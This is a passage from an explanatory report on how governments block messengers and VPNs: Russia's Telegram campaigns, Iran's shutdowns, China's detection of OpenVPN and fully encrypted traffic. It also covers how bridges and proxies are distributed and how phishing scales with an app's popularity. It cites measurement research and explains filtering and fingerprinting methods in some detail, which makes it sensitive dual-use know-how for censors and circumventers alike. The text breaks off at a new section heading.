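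Then she has to register. Signal and Telegram normally check a new user's phone number by sending it a code, often by text message, which a local phone company has to deliver. During the Iranian protests of September 2022, Signal said that the country's phone companies appeared to be blocking some of its codes.

Next, the app has to find the company's servers. It can look up their numerical addresses in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). Russia runs its own national version, and at least 13 websites, including WhatsApp's, disappeared from it in February 2026, according to *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*. Phones that rely on it get a reply that the sites don't exist. An app can avoid the directory by storing the addresses itself, but a censor can block those too.

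Newer filters identify apps by their traffic instead of its destination. They can't read encrypted messages, but the size and timing of the data often reveal which service sent it. Clubic's *Comment la Russie utilise l'IA pour filtrer le trafic Internet* compares this to guessing a parcel's contents from its weight. Once a filter recognizes an app, it can cut the connection or slow it until calls and photos fail.

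An attacker who controls none of a country's networks can still flood a messaging app's servers with junk requests. Kommersant's *Взять почту, телефон, Telegram* reports such an attack on Telegram in June 2019, mostly from mainland China. The day before, Hong Kong police had arrested Ivan Ip, who administered a Telegram group with 20,000 members, and made him give them access to his chat history.

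Even a working messaging app depends on Apple or Google to notify users of new messages. If those notifications stop, a user won't learn that a meeting has moved until they open the app.

Governments can also pressure an app's owner. French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, in August 2024. Telegram had left 2,460 legal requests unanswered since 2013, according to Lawfare, but its handling of requests changed very quickly after the arrest. A French cybercrime officer called the change in its handling of metadata requests "night and day". Nobody in France lost service as a result. But a protester who fears identification may be worse off with an app that works and responds to police requests than with one that is down.

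### Russia's first attempt

Russia first banned Telegram in April 2018, after the company refused to give the Federal Security Service (FSB) keys to decrypt users' messages, as Jauns.lv's *Россия объявила Павла Дурова в международный розыск и обвинила в "содействии терроризму"* recounts. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, had internet providers block the addresses of Telegram's servers. Telegram moved to servers rented from Amazon and Google and sent the new addresses to users' phones, partly through push notifications. Roskomnadzor then blocked larger and larger ranges of addresses. According to counts from that month, the total reached between 16 million and 20 million addresses, most of them belonging to Amazon and Google.

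Many other businesses rented servers from the same companies, so the block disrupted the messenger Viber, online shops and some of Google's own services, while Telegram kept working for most of its users. In May, Roskomnadzor asked Apple to remove Telegram from its Russian store and stop delivering the app's notifications, but the app stayed in the store.

Russia lifted the ban, which had never really worked, in June 2020. Roskomnadzor said it lifted it because Durov had shown he was ready to fight terrorism and extremism. The ban had also become embarrassing, because government bodies were using Telegram themselves, including to publish news about the coronavirus, and Durov was claiming at least 30 million users in Russia.

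Telegram survived Russia's attempt to block it because it could keep moving to new IP addresses. Russia relied on a list of blocked addresses, a crude tool that can't separate one customer of a cloud company from another.

### The second campaign

By 2025, Russian providers had filtering equipment in their networks that could examine the traffic itself, so the regulator no longer had to cut off millions of addresses to block one app. The regulator also moved more slowly, and this time it had a replacement to offer.

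Roskomnadzor began by restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025, saying that criminals used them for fraud and to recruit saboteurs. By the end of the year it had also moved against calls on FaceTime and Snapchat, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026).

Since September 2025, Russia has required new phones to come with Max, a messenger made by the state-owned company VK. Kottasová, Saltman and colleagues note in *Russia is restricting access to Telegram* that Telegram's founder, Durov, also co-founded VK, before he sold his shares and left Russia in 2014. People can use Max to chat, call, send money and connect to government services. Human rights groups have warned that it could enable mass surveillance.

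On February 10, 2026, Roskomnadzor began restricting all of Telegram. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia restricts Telegram in latest push to tighten internet control*, Russian officials usually use "restricting" to mean slowing an app until people can't use it. Complaints to outage trackers rose to about 15,000, mostly about photos and videos that wouldn't download. Officials said Telegram failed to protect personal data or stop fraud and terrorism, and the digital minister said it had ignored about 150,000 requests to remove illegal content. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, replied that Russia wanted to force its citizens onto an app "built for surveillance and political censorship".

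The slowdown did not affect everyone equally. In March, more than a dozen people in Russia described varying problems to Tubridy (2026) of The Moscow Times, and several in St. Petersburg could open Telegram on their phones only with a VPN. An uneven block is awkward for organizers because they can't tell whether someone ignored a message or never received it.

Russia tightened its restrictions on Telegram from about March 20. On April 10, 95% of attempts to reach Telegram from Russian networks failed, up from 79% the day before, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's Telegram crackdown hits record high, with 95% of requests failing* (2026). The figures come from OONI, a project whose volunteers test whether they can reach services from their own connections.

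Russia also pursued Durov personally. News of a criminal investigation came out in February, and in April he said investigators had sent a summons to his old address in St. Petersburg. On July 29 the FSB announced it had charged him with aiding terrorism and was putting him on an international wanted list. It accused Telegram of leaving up channels, chats and bots that Ukrainian intelligence used to organize attacks. It also said Ukrainian agents had posed as young women on a dating service inside Telegram to recruit Russians, and that police had detained 46 of the service's users. Jauns.lv notes that no one has independently confirmed the claims about the dating service, and that the FSB hasn't made clear whether it asked Telegram to remove the material. Telegram's account on X responded with a picture of Durov raising his middle finger (Gea, 2026, *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov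 with aiding terrorism*).

Carnegie Politika (2026) argues that the French and Russian cases against Durov are very different, although both concern criminal content that Telegram failed to remove. One practical difference is that France had him in custody, while Russia has so far been limited to formal measures. RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reported one such measure, his designation as a "terrorist" and "extremist" shortly before the parliamentary elections in September.

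### How many Russians still use Telegram

Durov said on April 4 that 65 million Russians were opening Telegram through a VPN every day and that more than 50 million were sending messages. Centrum.cz's *Kreml odstřihl vlastní vojáky od Telegramu* points out that nobody independent has verified this, that Durov has an obvious interest in the number, and that he gave it six days before the worst of the blocking.

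Other figures seem to contradict each other. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports a steep fall in Telegram's audience, while CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports growth, using estimates from the analytics company Digital Budget.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
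|---|---|---|
| OONI | Failed attempts to connect | 95% on April 10, 2026 |
| Durov | People opening Telegram through a VPN each day | 65 million in early April 2026 |
| BFM.ru | Daily reach | Down 50% from January to May 2026 |
| Digital Budget | Android users active at least once a month | Up from 91 million to 114 million, September 2025 to September 2026 |

These trends could all be real. A failed test shows that the direct route is blocked, but people can still connect through a VPN. Someone who opened Telegram every day in January and once a week in May counts as a monthly user in both months, but isn't in the daily figure on most days in May.

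The daily figure matters more to organizers, because a movement could keep nearly all its Telegram users and still be unable to get a quick answer from them. If everyone's chance of opening Telegram on a given day falls by half, and people open it independently of one another, the chance that two particular people both open it that day falls by three quarters. Friends and colleagues probably regain access together, so the actual drop would be smaller.

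The total of 114 million is hard to believe, because Russia has roughly 145 million people, including small children, and the count leaves out iPhones. CNews also gives WhatsApp 89.4 million users in January 2026, but Digital Budget describes a steady decline from 82 million the previous September, so the article seems to mix two different counts. The direction of change is probably more reliable than the totals, but it became harder to check in early October, when the audience-measurement company Mediascope hid its messenger data.

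According to Digital Budget, WhatsApp lost about 30% of its users in the year that Telegram grew. A plausible reason, which marketing and media specialists gave to CNews, is that people use Telegram for its channels and bots as well as for private chats, so they may keep it for news even after moving their conversations elsewhere. A movement might keep its Telegram channel's audience in the same way while its committees move to other apps.

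At the end of November 2026, Russia was still blocking Telegram, which was helping users get around the block. Many reach it through proxies, which are servers that forward the app's traffic. Antipov (2026), in *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок*, reports that proxies now last only minutes because the filters can cut individual connections without blocking a provider's whole infrastructure. Durov called tools for getting around blocks "God's work", and earlier that month Telegram began letting VPN sellers in authoritarian countries accept more kinds of payment through its bots, according to Charter'97's *Durov Has Allowed Users In Authoritarian Countries To Pay For VPNs* (2026).

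Max also depends on foreign companies. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores in June and July. One consultant thinks the removals may be why WhatsApp's audience grew slightly in July and August, for the first time in a year.

### Where Iran's users went

Durov often compares Russia with Iran, which he says tried the same strategy eight years ago and failed. Iran is a useful test of whether blocking a dominant app scatters its users, because about 40 million Iranians, roughly half the population, used Telegram.

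Iran's government first blocked Telegram for about two weeks in January 2018, after a wave of protests. According to *Censorship of Telegram*, an encyclopedia article, the member of parliament Mahmoud Sadeghi said that 30 million people, three quarters of Telegram's Iranian users, turned to VPNs instead of local apps. If he was right, and if those who regained access were a random sample of users, about 56% of pairs of users (0.75 × 0.75) could still have reached each other on Telegram. President Hassan Rouhani agreed that Iran should break Telegram's monopoly but doubted that another block would make local apps more popular. The authorities blocked Telegram again anyway on May 1.

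A politician's rounded estimate from a two-week block is weak evidence about the effects of a ban that lasts for years. Durov says that most Iranians still use Telegram, but he has little reason to be neutral about either Iran or Russia. A 2021 survey by the Iranian Students Polling Agency found WhatsApp well ahead of Telegram, which suggests that the ban eventually ended Telegram's dominance.

Even so, many Iranians gathered on WhatsApp, another foreign messenger, rather than scattering across dozens of small apps. The government blocked WhatsApp too in September 2022. If 80% of a movement moves together from one app to another, its concentration index hardly changes. The ban does interrupt contact during the move, and the censor can then prepare to target the new app.

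For about a year after the protests, the Iranian government offered a customized version of Telegram that it controlled, so some Iranians who seemed loyal to Telegram may not have been using the original app. Keeping people on such a version could be more useful to a state that wants to watch them than driving them to other apps.

### Signal and its proxies

By the end of January 2021, Iran was blocking Signal because many people had installed it at once. Earlier that month, WhatsApp had announced new privacy terms, which many users took to mean that it would share more of their data with Facebook. Elon Musk told his Twitter followers to "Use Signal", and downloads jumped around the world, including in Iran.

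This is probably the closest case so far to what people fear from AI advice. Users in many countries received the same recommendation within days, and a government reacted within weeks. But the recommendation came from a billionaire, newspapers and worried friends, and WhatsApp's announcement probably did more than any of them to make people switch.

Signal responded in February 2021 by letting users connect through proxies. A volunteer in another country sets up a small server and shares a link to it. When an Iranian user opens the link, the app sends its traffic to that server, which passes it on to Signal. To the Iranian internet provider, this looks much like a visit to an ordinary encrypted website. The volunteer can't read the messages but can see the internet address of each phone that connects.

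Signal encouraged volunteers to share the proxy links privately, since censors could read any public list. This made the proxies harder to block, but it also made them harder for users to find, and someone with no friends abroad might never get a link. Researchers soon warned that censors could also identify proxies by testing suspicious servers, even if no link had leaked.

An assistant that gave everyone who asked the same proxy address would probably get that proxy blocked.

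Signal had earlier used a technique called domain fronting to avoid being blocked in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It disguised its traffic as visits to popular services hosted by Google, so a censor could not block Signal without blocking those services too. The technique worked only as long as the hosting company allowed it. Google ended its support in April 2018, and when Signal planned to use Amazon's network in the same way, Amazon threatened to suspend its account.

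In August 2024, Russia and Venezuela blocked Signal within about a day of each other. Russia cited its laws against terrorism and extremism. Venezuela acted less than two weeks after a disputed presidential election, as President Nicolás Maduro was also suspending X. Russia's block has lasted, and in the OONI tests of April 10, 2026, 89% of attempts to reach Signal there failed, the same share as for WhatsApp. Arab News' *Russia opens criminal investigation against Telegram app founder Pavel Durov* (2026) also lists Viber among the messengers Russia has blocked.

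Russia blocked Signal 18 months before it began to slow Telegram, as one would expect if popularity protects an app. Another explanation is that Signal can't read its users' messages, so a government that wants their contents gains little by bargaining with the company. It may try to steal accounts instead. These cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### The link that broke everywhere

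In July 2026 part of Telegram failed all over the world without any repressive government attacking it. The cause was an American sanctions list.

On July 13 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on First VPN Service, which ransomware gangs had used and European police had shut down in May. The Treasury's list of the service's web addresses included its Telegram support channel, which had a t.me address. Telegram uses that domain for short links to groups, channels and profiles. TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide* explains that the companies that run .me domains suspended all of t.me because they can't switch off a single channel. The links stopped working for about 19 hours.

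It is still unclear who made the decision. Identity Digital, which handles the technical side of .me, said the Treasury's sanctions office had requested the block. The registry in Montenegro said only that it had suspended the domain because of the listing. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram's short-link domain* (2026) cites a technology site's view that the suspension was probably a mistake, since the sanctions didn't cover t.me itself and the registry operator had apparently never contacted Telegram. The domain came back after Telegram deleted the channel.

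Telegram's app kept working throughout, so people already in a group could go on talking. But if the nurse had put a QR code for a Telegram group on the wall that evening, people who scanned it would have got an error. Telegram had a fallback domain, telegram.me, registered in 2014 according to CNews' *Домен Telegram по всему миру заблокировали из-за сервиса VPN* (2026), but it was little help to anyone who had already printed posters with the blocked address and didn't know the two were interchangeable. Durov soon announced that Telegram had bought another spare domain, t.you.

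French police also once blocked t.me by accident. Internet providers sent people who followed its links to an Interior Ministry warning page, and Internet Society's *Oups French Government Mistakenly Blocks Telegram Access for Millions* reports that code on the page appeared to record each visitor under a pornography tag. The short outage may therefore have left the authorities with records linking innocent Telegram users to a crime.

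### What it costs to block a popular app

Dominant apps attract state campaigns that small ones wouldn't. Rouhani objected to Telegram's monopoly itself and wanted to break it, and Russia built Max to replace apps that nearly everyone used. But Telegram's popularity also made it harder to block, in two ways.

The 2018 block on Telegram mainly harmed other companies, whose services shared addresses with Telegram's. Better filters have reduced that harm but not eliminated it. In November 2026 many Russians couldn't download or update apps from Google Play. UA.News' *W Rosji pojawiły się problemy z pobieraniem i aktualizowaniem aplikacji* quotes an expert who suspects that Russia's block on YouTube was the cause, because both services use the same Google servers. Durov blamed the fight against VPNs for an April payment failure.

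Blocking Telegram also harms people the government needs. Soldiers in a Russian anti-drone unit told Reuters that Telegram was vital and that many had no alternative, according to Centrum.cz. A military blogger complained that Roskomnadzor was leaving the troops with "carrier pigeons". State media, the Kremlin and Roskomnadzor itself used Telegram too. Better filters don't reduce this harm, because it comes from blocking the intended app. A state-backed replacement can reduce it if people accept the new app. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations guesses that the Russian government expected the complaints and decided that the block was worth it.

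An app's popularity also gives people a reason to get around a block. After the February restrictions, the VPN provider AmneziaVPN told TechRadar that it was seeing a "huge wave" of new users (*Telegram CEO condemns new restrictions in Russia*). In June, CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) reported that advertisers were increasing their Telegram budgets because the antimonopoly regulator, which had declared such advertising illegal, hadn't yet begun to fine them. Russians whose customers and favorite channels were still on Telegram had more reason to install a VPN for it than for an app they used only to plan protests.

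Courts may consider the harm to ordinary users where they are free to. A Spanish judge suspended Telegram in March 2024 at the request of media companies that accused it of spreading copyrighted material, and withdrew the order three days later as "excessive and disproportionate". But an app's popularity doesn't always prevent a block. Iraq and Jordan both blocked Telegram in November 2026, citing national security.

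If the hospital movement uses the country's most popular messenger, it should probably prepare for several days of disruption rather than a permanent loss of contact. Most users will look for a way around the block, and the company has the money to help them. A movement on an app that few others use can't count on either, so it needs a fallback more.

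## How states block VPNs and cut off the internet

When a government blocks a popular messenger, many people turn to VPNs, so the government tries to block those too. It should be easier for a movement to use a variety of VPNs than a variety of messengers, because people on different VPNs can still message each other. But VPNs that look different in an app store can look nearly identical to a censor, who may be able to block several of them at once.

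### Brands and protocols

An assistant that recommends a VPN will probably name a brand, such as NordVPN or Amnezia. Each brand has its own app, website and servers. The app and the server communicate using a protocol, a set of rules for starting a connection, encrypting it and packaging the data. Many brands use the same few protocols, such as OpenVPN and WireGuard.

A government can target a single VPN brand, for example by having its app removed from app stores or by listing its servers and blocking each one. Blocking a protocol requires equipment that recognizes its traffic, but it works against every brand that uses the protocol, including brands the censor has never heard of.

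| What the state blocks | What fails | Does another brand help? |
|---|---|---|
| An app in the app store | New downloads and updates of that app | Usually |
| One brand's servers | That brand | Usually |
| A hosting company's addresses | Every VPN that rents servers there | Only if its servers are elsewhere |
| A protocol | Every VPN that relies on it | Only if it uses another protocol |
| Everything except approved traffic | Nearly every VPN | Rarely |
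| All international traffic | Every VPN | No |

Suppose the hospital movement's members are spread evenly across four VPN brands. The concentration index by brand is 0.25, and blocking one brand cuts off a quarter of the members. But if three of the brands use OpenVPN, the index by protocol is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and a filter that recognizes OpenVPN cuts off three quarters of them. Many apps offer several protocols, so some people could get back online by changing a setting, if they knew to try it.

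Companies that sell censorship equipment study individual VPN brands as well as protocols. In September 2025, hacktivists published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded by Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. For *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6.9 million domain names from the files and tested them in several countries. One file, a list of NordVPN's servers, contained 4,810 domains that China was blocking. Geedge also had a program that took VPN apps apart to find the addresses and traffic patterns that would identify them. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including VPNs, Tor and Signal.

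### How a filter recognizes OpenVPN

In *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested how a censor could detect OpenVPN, with permission from Merit, an internet provider serving about a million people in the United States. For a week in August 2021, a program searched a copy of Merit's traffic for connections that began like OpenVPN connections. The order and size of the opening messages can reveal OpenVPN even though their contents are encrypted. When the program found a likely match, a second program contacted the server and used its reactions to assess whether it ran OpenVPN. China had already used a similar two-step method against other tools.

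To test the system, the researchers connected to commercial VPNs about 50 times in each of 81 configurations. The VPN companies sold 41 of these configurations as "obfuscated", meaning that they disguised the traffic.

| | Configurations identified | Connections identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OpenVPN | 39 of 40 | 1,718 of 2,000 (86%) |
| Obfuscated | 34 of 41 | 1,468 of 2,020 (73%) |

The disguises failed partly because the companies had made the same choices. Four of the five most popular VPN companies used almost the same simple scrambling method, which left the pattern recognizable. Most companies also kept their disguised servers next to undisguised ones, so finding an undisguised server exposed the others nearby. One address hosted a disguised service from one company and undisguised servers from another, so a single block could have cut off someone who had bought both services in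 case one was blocked.

The system raised few false alarms. It flagged 3,638 of the more than 10 million connections that were long enough to judge, excluding the researchers' own. The researchers found evidence that 3,245 of the flagged connections were OpenVPN, so at most 0.0039% of all the connections judged were false alarms. They conclude that a censor could block OpenVPN without blocking much other traffic.

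That conclusion is a bit too strong, because most of the real OpenVPN traffic had nothing to do with evading censorship. One device, apparently a smart locker at an American university, accounted for 2,580 of the flagged connections. A censor who blocked them would have identified the protocol correctly but disabled the locker.

Businesses' reliance on the same protocols therefore gives protesters some protection from blocking, though a government can remove it by exempting the businesses from the block. Vedomosti's *Роскомнадзор ограничил доступ к 400 VPN-сервисам* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor urged owners of Russian VPNs to stop using foreign encryption protocols and offered to put organizations that couldn't do so on a "white list".

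### Blocking what looks random

Some tools encrypt everything from the first byte so that filters have no familiar pattern to recognize. In November 2021, Chinese users of two such tools, Shadowsocks and VMess, reported that their servers had stopped working.

In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues sent test data from servers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco, changing one feature at a time. They found that the firewall's filter let a connection through if the first data contained enough readable text, was clearly not random, or resembled ordinary web traffic. It treated any other connection as a circumvention tool. The tools' traffic stood out because so little other traffic looks like random noise.

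Such a crude rule also blocks innocent traffic. The rules the researchers inferred would have blocked 0.6% of the 1.7 billion connections in a record from the University of Colorado. China reduced the damage by applying the rules only to certain networks, mostly those of companies that rent out servers, and by blocking only about 26% of the suspicious connections to them.

Users gained little from that restraint. A VPN may open many connections in a few minutes, and the chance that ten in a row get through is under 5%. Each block also kept the user from reaching the same server for up to three minutes.

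Starting in January 2022, developers changed their tools to get past the filter, and the changes still worked more than a year later. According to slides for Wu's talk of the same title, the blocking stopped on March 15, 2023. It had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president, so the timing may have been political. If so, a VPN that normally works might fail in the week of a protest.

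More recent measurements suggest that the three countries filter quite differently. Sheffey and colleagues found that China's censors gave false answers to address lookups for 218,339 of the 6.9 million domains in the study. Iran was using a much stricter method by mid-2025. Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, cites research showing that the network passed only address lookups and web traffic and silently dropped everything else. Under a rule like that, any VPN has to make its traffic look like web traffic. Searches for VPNs rose by about 707% during the blackout, but many of those searching presumably had no connection good enough to download one.

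*ProtoScan* (2025), which measured web censorship, found that Russia filters mostly inside individual internet providers rather than at the country's borders, so blocking can differ between networks. In late November 2026, the Red Atlas project found that connections to foreign servers were breaking in one part of the mobile network MTS, but not in another part or on its competitor MegaFon. An assistant that says a VPN "works in Russia" may therefore be right for some users but not others.

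### Russia's campaign against VPNs

Russia has never banned VPNs outright. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) describes a 2017 law that required VPNs to block whatever Russia blocks, and required internet providers to cut off VPNs that refused. Roskomnadzor had restricted 439 VPNs by January 2026, 70% more than three months earlier, according to Vedomosti. By then it was also targeting protocols that many VPN brands share, including VLESS and SOCKS5.

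Russia has also restricted advice on getting around blocks. In 2018 it prohibited internet providers from using the page that announces a block to explain how to get around it. At the end of 2024 it banned publishing information on how to create VPN services, and in 2025 it banned advertising them. These rules may give Russians more reason to ask a foreign AI assistant for help, but they may also leave the assistant with fewer up-to-date Russian guides to learn from.

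iPhone owners depend heavily on Apple, because they get nearly all their apps from its store. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) reports that Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's request in 2025, nearly 60% of all the apps it removed for governments worldwide. Of these, 468 were "utility" apps, a category that includes VPNs but also other things. In March 2026 it removed Streisand, V2Box, v2RayTun, Happ and Proxy Utility. Several of these apps can connect to any compatible server, so removing one affects customers of many different services.

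Apple told Human Rights Watch that it might have to close its Russian App Store if it disobeyed lawful orders, and that this would be worse for its users. The concern is reasonable, since users would also lose independent news apps, but Apple's compliance lets Russia make a whole list of recommended VPNs unavailable to new iPhone users without blocking any servers. Google was less compliant, and a Russian court fined it 22.8 million rubles (about $300,000) in February for failing to remove VPN apps.

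The government also made popular Russian apps help find VPN servers. In April 2026 the digital ministry told more than 20 of the largest internet companies to record which customers used VPNs and refuse them service. RKS Global, a group of internet freedom experts, found at least 30 major apps collecting this information. One of its experts told Human Rights Watch that the authorities later attacked the VPNs using addresses the apps had gathered.

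If the expert is right, the more people share a VPN server, the sooner it is detected. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per day of opening one of these apps with the VPN on. A server with 10 users has a 90% chance of going undetected that day, but one with 500 users has less than a 1% chance.

The heaviest blocking came in the summer and fall. In June, according to one of its developers, Amnezia lost server addresses in bulk while attackers flooded its service and sent its staff phishing emails. It took a month and a half to recover. In early August, about 20 VPN providers were disrupted at once. One of them told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had blocked whole ranges of addresses belonging to companies that rent servers to VPNs. This is probably the clearest case of different brands failing together because they rented from the same companies. Azatutyun's *ՌԴ-ում VPN ծառայությունների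 լայնածավալ արգելափակում է իրականացվել* quotes the opposition politician Leonid Volkov, who thinks the authorities had been collecting addresses and waited to attack until September's parliamentary elections were near.

After Russia's parliamentary elections, ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions in a single week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). Amnezia told TechRadar that this wave hadn't affected it because it had rebuilt its servers and updated its protocol after June (TechRadar's *Ryssland trappar upp blockeringen av VPN-tjänster efter valet till statsduman*). Amnezia has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, technical differences between VPNs can still keep some of them running.

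By November, some people who ran VPN servers were losing them within minutes. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, reports an analysis of about 1.3 million messages that VPN administrators exchanged over 15 months. One administrator lost 19 IP addresses in a single minute on November 5. Another's first server lasted more than a year, the next two about 40 days each, and the fourth four days.

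The messages come from one professional community, and the analysis included no independent network measurements. Complaints about failures can also rise for reasons other than blocking. They peaked on August 15, apparently because a cooling system broke in a foreign data center. The speedup in November coincided with the completion of a machine-learning filter that cost 2.27 billion rubles, but Antipov notes no direct evidence of a link.

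Even so, VPN downloads keep growing, and Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that 57 million Russians use a VPN. Durov's figure of 65 million for Telegram alone is higher, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. Human Rights Watch also warns that blocking makes people switch VPNs repeatedly, and that they may end up with one that keeps records or shares data with the authorities. Someone who followed a good recommendation in January could therefore be using a bad VPN by June, after three replacements that nobody had vetted.

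### The payment failures of April 2026

Blocking VPNs can also damage services that the government wants to keep. In early April 2026, Russian banking apps failed over a weekend, and many people blamed the campaign against VPNs. The explanation is plausible, but the two sources for it are weak.

Maruccia (2026), in *Russia's attempt to block VPNs is causing widespread banking outages*, reports that Durov wrote on April 4 that the government's efforts to block VPNs had caused the outages and that cash had briefly become the only way to pay. Durov was fighting the same government over Telegram, and he didn't run the filters or the banks. Maruccia also cites Bloomberg's unnamed industry sources, who said more cautiously that the crackdown might have caused the outages and that Roskomnadzor's filtering system had reportedly become overloaded.

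An overloaded filter could break banking apps, since their traffic passes through the same equipment. But banks also have failures of their own, and neither account includes measurements that would rule one out. The weekend is therefore only weak evidence that collateral damage restrains Russia, especially since the blocking got worse afterwards. According to Meduza, the government's next three-year budget includes a record 60 billion rubles for filtering traffic.

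### Secret addresses for everyone

Tor, a network that hides where its users are and what they visit, has had a version of this problem for more than a decade. It passes each user's traffic through several volunteers' servers, called relays, and publishes a list of these relays so that its software can find them. Censors used the list to block them. Tor responded with bridges, which are entry servers that it leaves off the list. Xue and colleagues describe how censors then learned to recognize Tor's traffic, how Tor disguised it, and how the censors began contacting suspected bridges to check what they were.

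However well a bridge is disguised, people still have to learn its address, and a censor can also read any address posted on a public web page. If a website gives each visitor the addresses of three bridges chosen at random from 1,000, a censor who visits 1,000 times will find about 95% of them.

One answer is to ration bridge addresses, giving each person a few and repeating the same ones if they ask again. A censor with 50 accounts would then find about 14% of the bridges and need more accounts to find others. This only works if accounts are harder for a police force to get than for a nurse, which is often doubtful. Registering with a phone number or a foreign email address may be easy for an officer but risky for a nurse.

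Another approach is to pass bridges along through trusted contacts. If 16 people share a bridge and one of them is an informer, the censor can block that bridge but learns nothing about other bridges. The group can find the informer by splitting between two new bridges, seeing which one gets blocked, and then splitting that bridge's users again. Four more blocks would identify one person. Researchers have designed systems that track suspicion in roughly this way, including Salmon in 2016. But a patient informer could leave the bridge unblocked and let the police record who connects to it. Like Signal's proxy links, this approach also doesn't help people who have no trusted contacts.

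The third approach is rotation, replacing addresses before the censor finds them. How often to do this depends on the censor's speed, which researchers have measured by trying to connect to Tor bridges every 20 minutes from China, Iran and Kazakhstan, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). A new address every month is about enough if a server usually lasts 40 days. If it lasts three minutes, as some Russian administrators reported in November, no one could keep up by hand, and operators would also need a safe way to send users each new address.

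An AI assistant that answers anyone is in much the same position as the public web page. Its company could limit how many addresses each account receives, but it has no way to know whom to trust, and a model that learned an address in training can't replace it when it stops working. An assistant should therefore never give out addresses that have to stay secret. It can still explain what a bridge is, where to request one and why to get it from a friend abroad if possible, because that advice still works even if the police read it.

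Popularity can get a VPN blocked. According to Human Rights Myanmar, censors in Myanmar blocked VPN apps as they became popular, and people had to keep downloading new ones. An activist in Sudan had suspected the same. Being widely recommended is therefore riskier for small VPNs than for large brands, whose server lists the censors already have.

### When all traffic stops

Every VPN needs some connection that the government hasn't cut. On January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran cut nearly all its links to the global internet, and by late that evening international traffic had fallen almost to zero, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The shutdown lasted until January 25. Another began on March 1 and lasted 86 days.

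Iran can do this because nearly all its international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, counted the Iranian devices that answered scans from abroad. The number fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to about 19,000 near its end, a drop of 98%. It made little difference which company a device depended on:

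| Type of network | Drop in visible devices, January 7 to 16 |
|---|---|
| State telecom | 98.7% |
| Commercial internet providers | 95.5% |
| Mobile networks | 94.4% |

These figures count devices visible to foreign scanners, not people, and most phones never respond to such scans. They still show that switching providers would hardly have helped. Switching VPNs would hardly have helped either. Even if the five organizers had each chosen a different messenger and a different VPN, any of those ten services that depended on servers abroad would have failed.

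Iran also kept its domestic network running, which lets government offices and essential services operate while foreign traffic is cut off. This reduces the collateral damage of a shutdown, weakening a deterrent that sometimes keeps states from blocking popular apps. Organizers may also face a bad choice, because the messengers most likely to keep working are domestic ones that the state can monitor. Russia has been moving in a similar direction since spring 2025, with local shutdowns that block everything except a list of approved sites.

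The remaining options are independent links and offline means. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka cite research on how people got around the January shutdown with Starlink, which connects to the internet by satellite, and with mesh tools, which pass messages directly between nearby devices. A satellite terminal doesn't need the national gateway, but it costs money, and owning one can be a crime. One terminal can get news and video out of the country, but that isn't usually the problem a local committee has. The nurse can't use it to reach a bus driver who has no connection. For that she needs a mesh app, which has its own weaknesses, a phone line if calls still work, or someone to carry the message in person.

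The committee also needs to know when to switch. In the days before the January shutdown, Iranians' phones often appeared connected while apps failed to load. During the shutdown, between 80% and 88% of Iran's blocks of internet addresses still appeared in the global routing system, so a monitor that checked only routing would have shown the country as online. A rule such as "if the internet goes down, meet at the depot" would have left people arguing about whether it was down. A better rule would be that if nobody has received a message from the group by six o'clock, everyone goes to the depot at seven.

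## Phishing, fake apps and security flaws in shared tools

A government may prefer breaking into people's messaging accounts to blocking the app, because they keep talking and the police can listen. Breaking in takes preparation, such as writing a convincing fake message, building a fake app or finding a flaw in the real one, but the attacker can reuse most of that work against anyone who uses the same app. "Targeting tends to scale with popularity," Dan Black, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop.

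How much an attacker gains when a movement shares one app depends on which part of the attack takes the most work. Suppose that 2% of people who receive a fake message from their messenger's support team fall for it. In a movement of 1,000 people with 800 on Signal, a fake Signal message would catch about 16. If the members were spread evenly across five messengers, it would catch about four, and the police would need five versions to catch 20. But a new version may need little more than a different name and logo, so spreading out would hardly slow them down. It would do more to slow a search for software flaws, because experts may need months to find one and have to start again for each app unless the apps share code.

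### Stolen accounts

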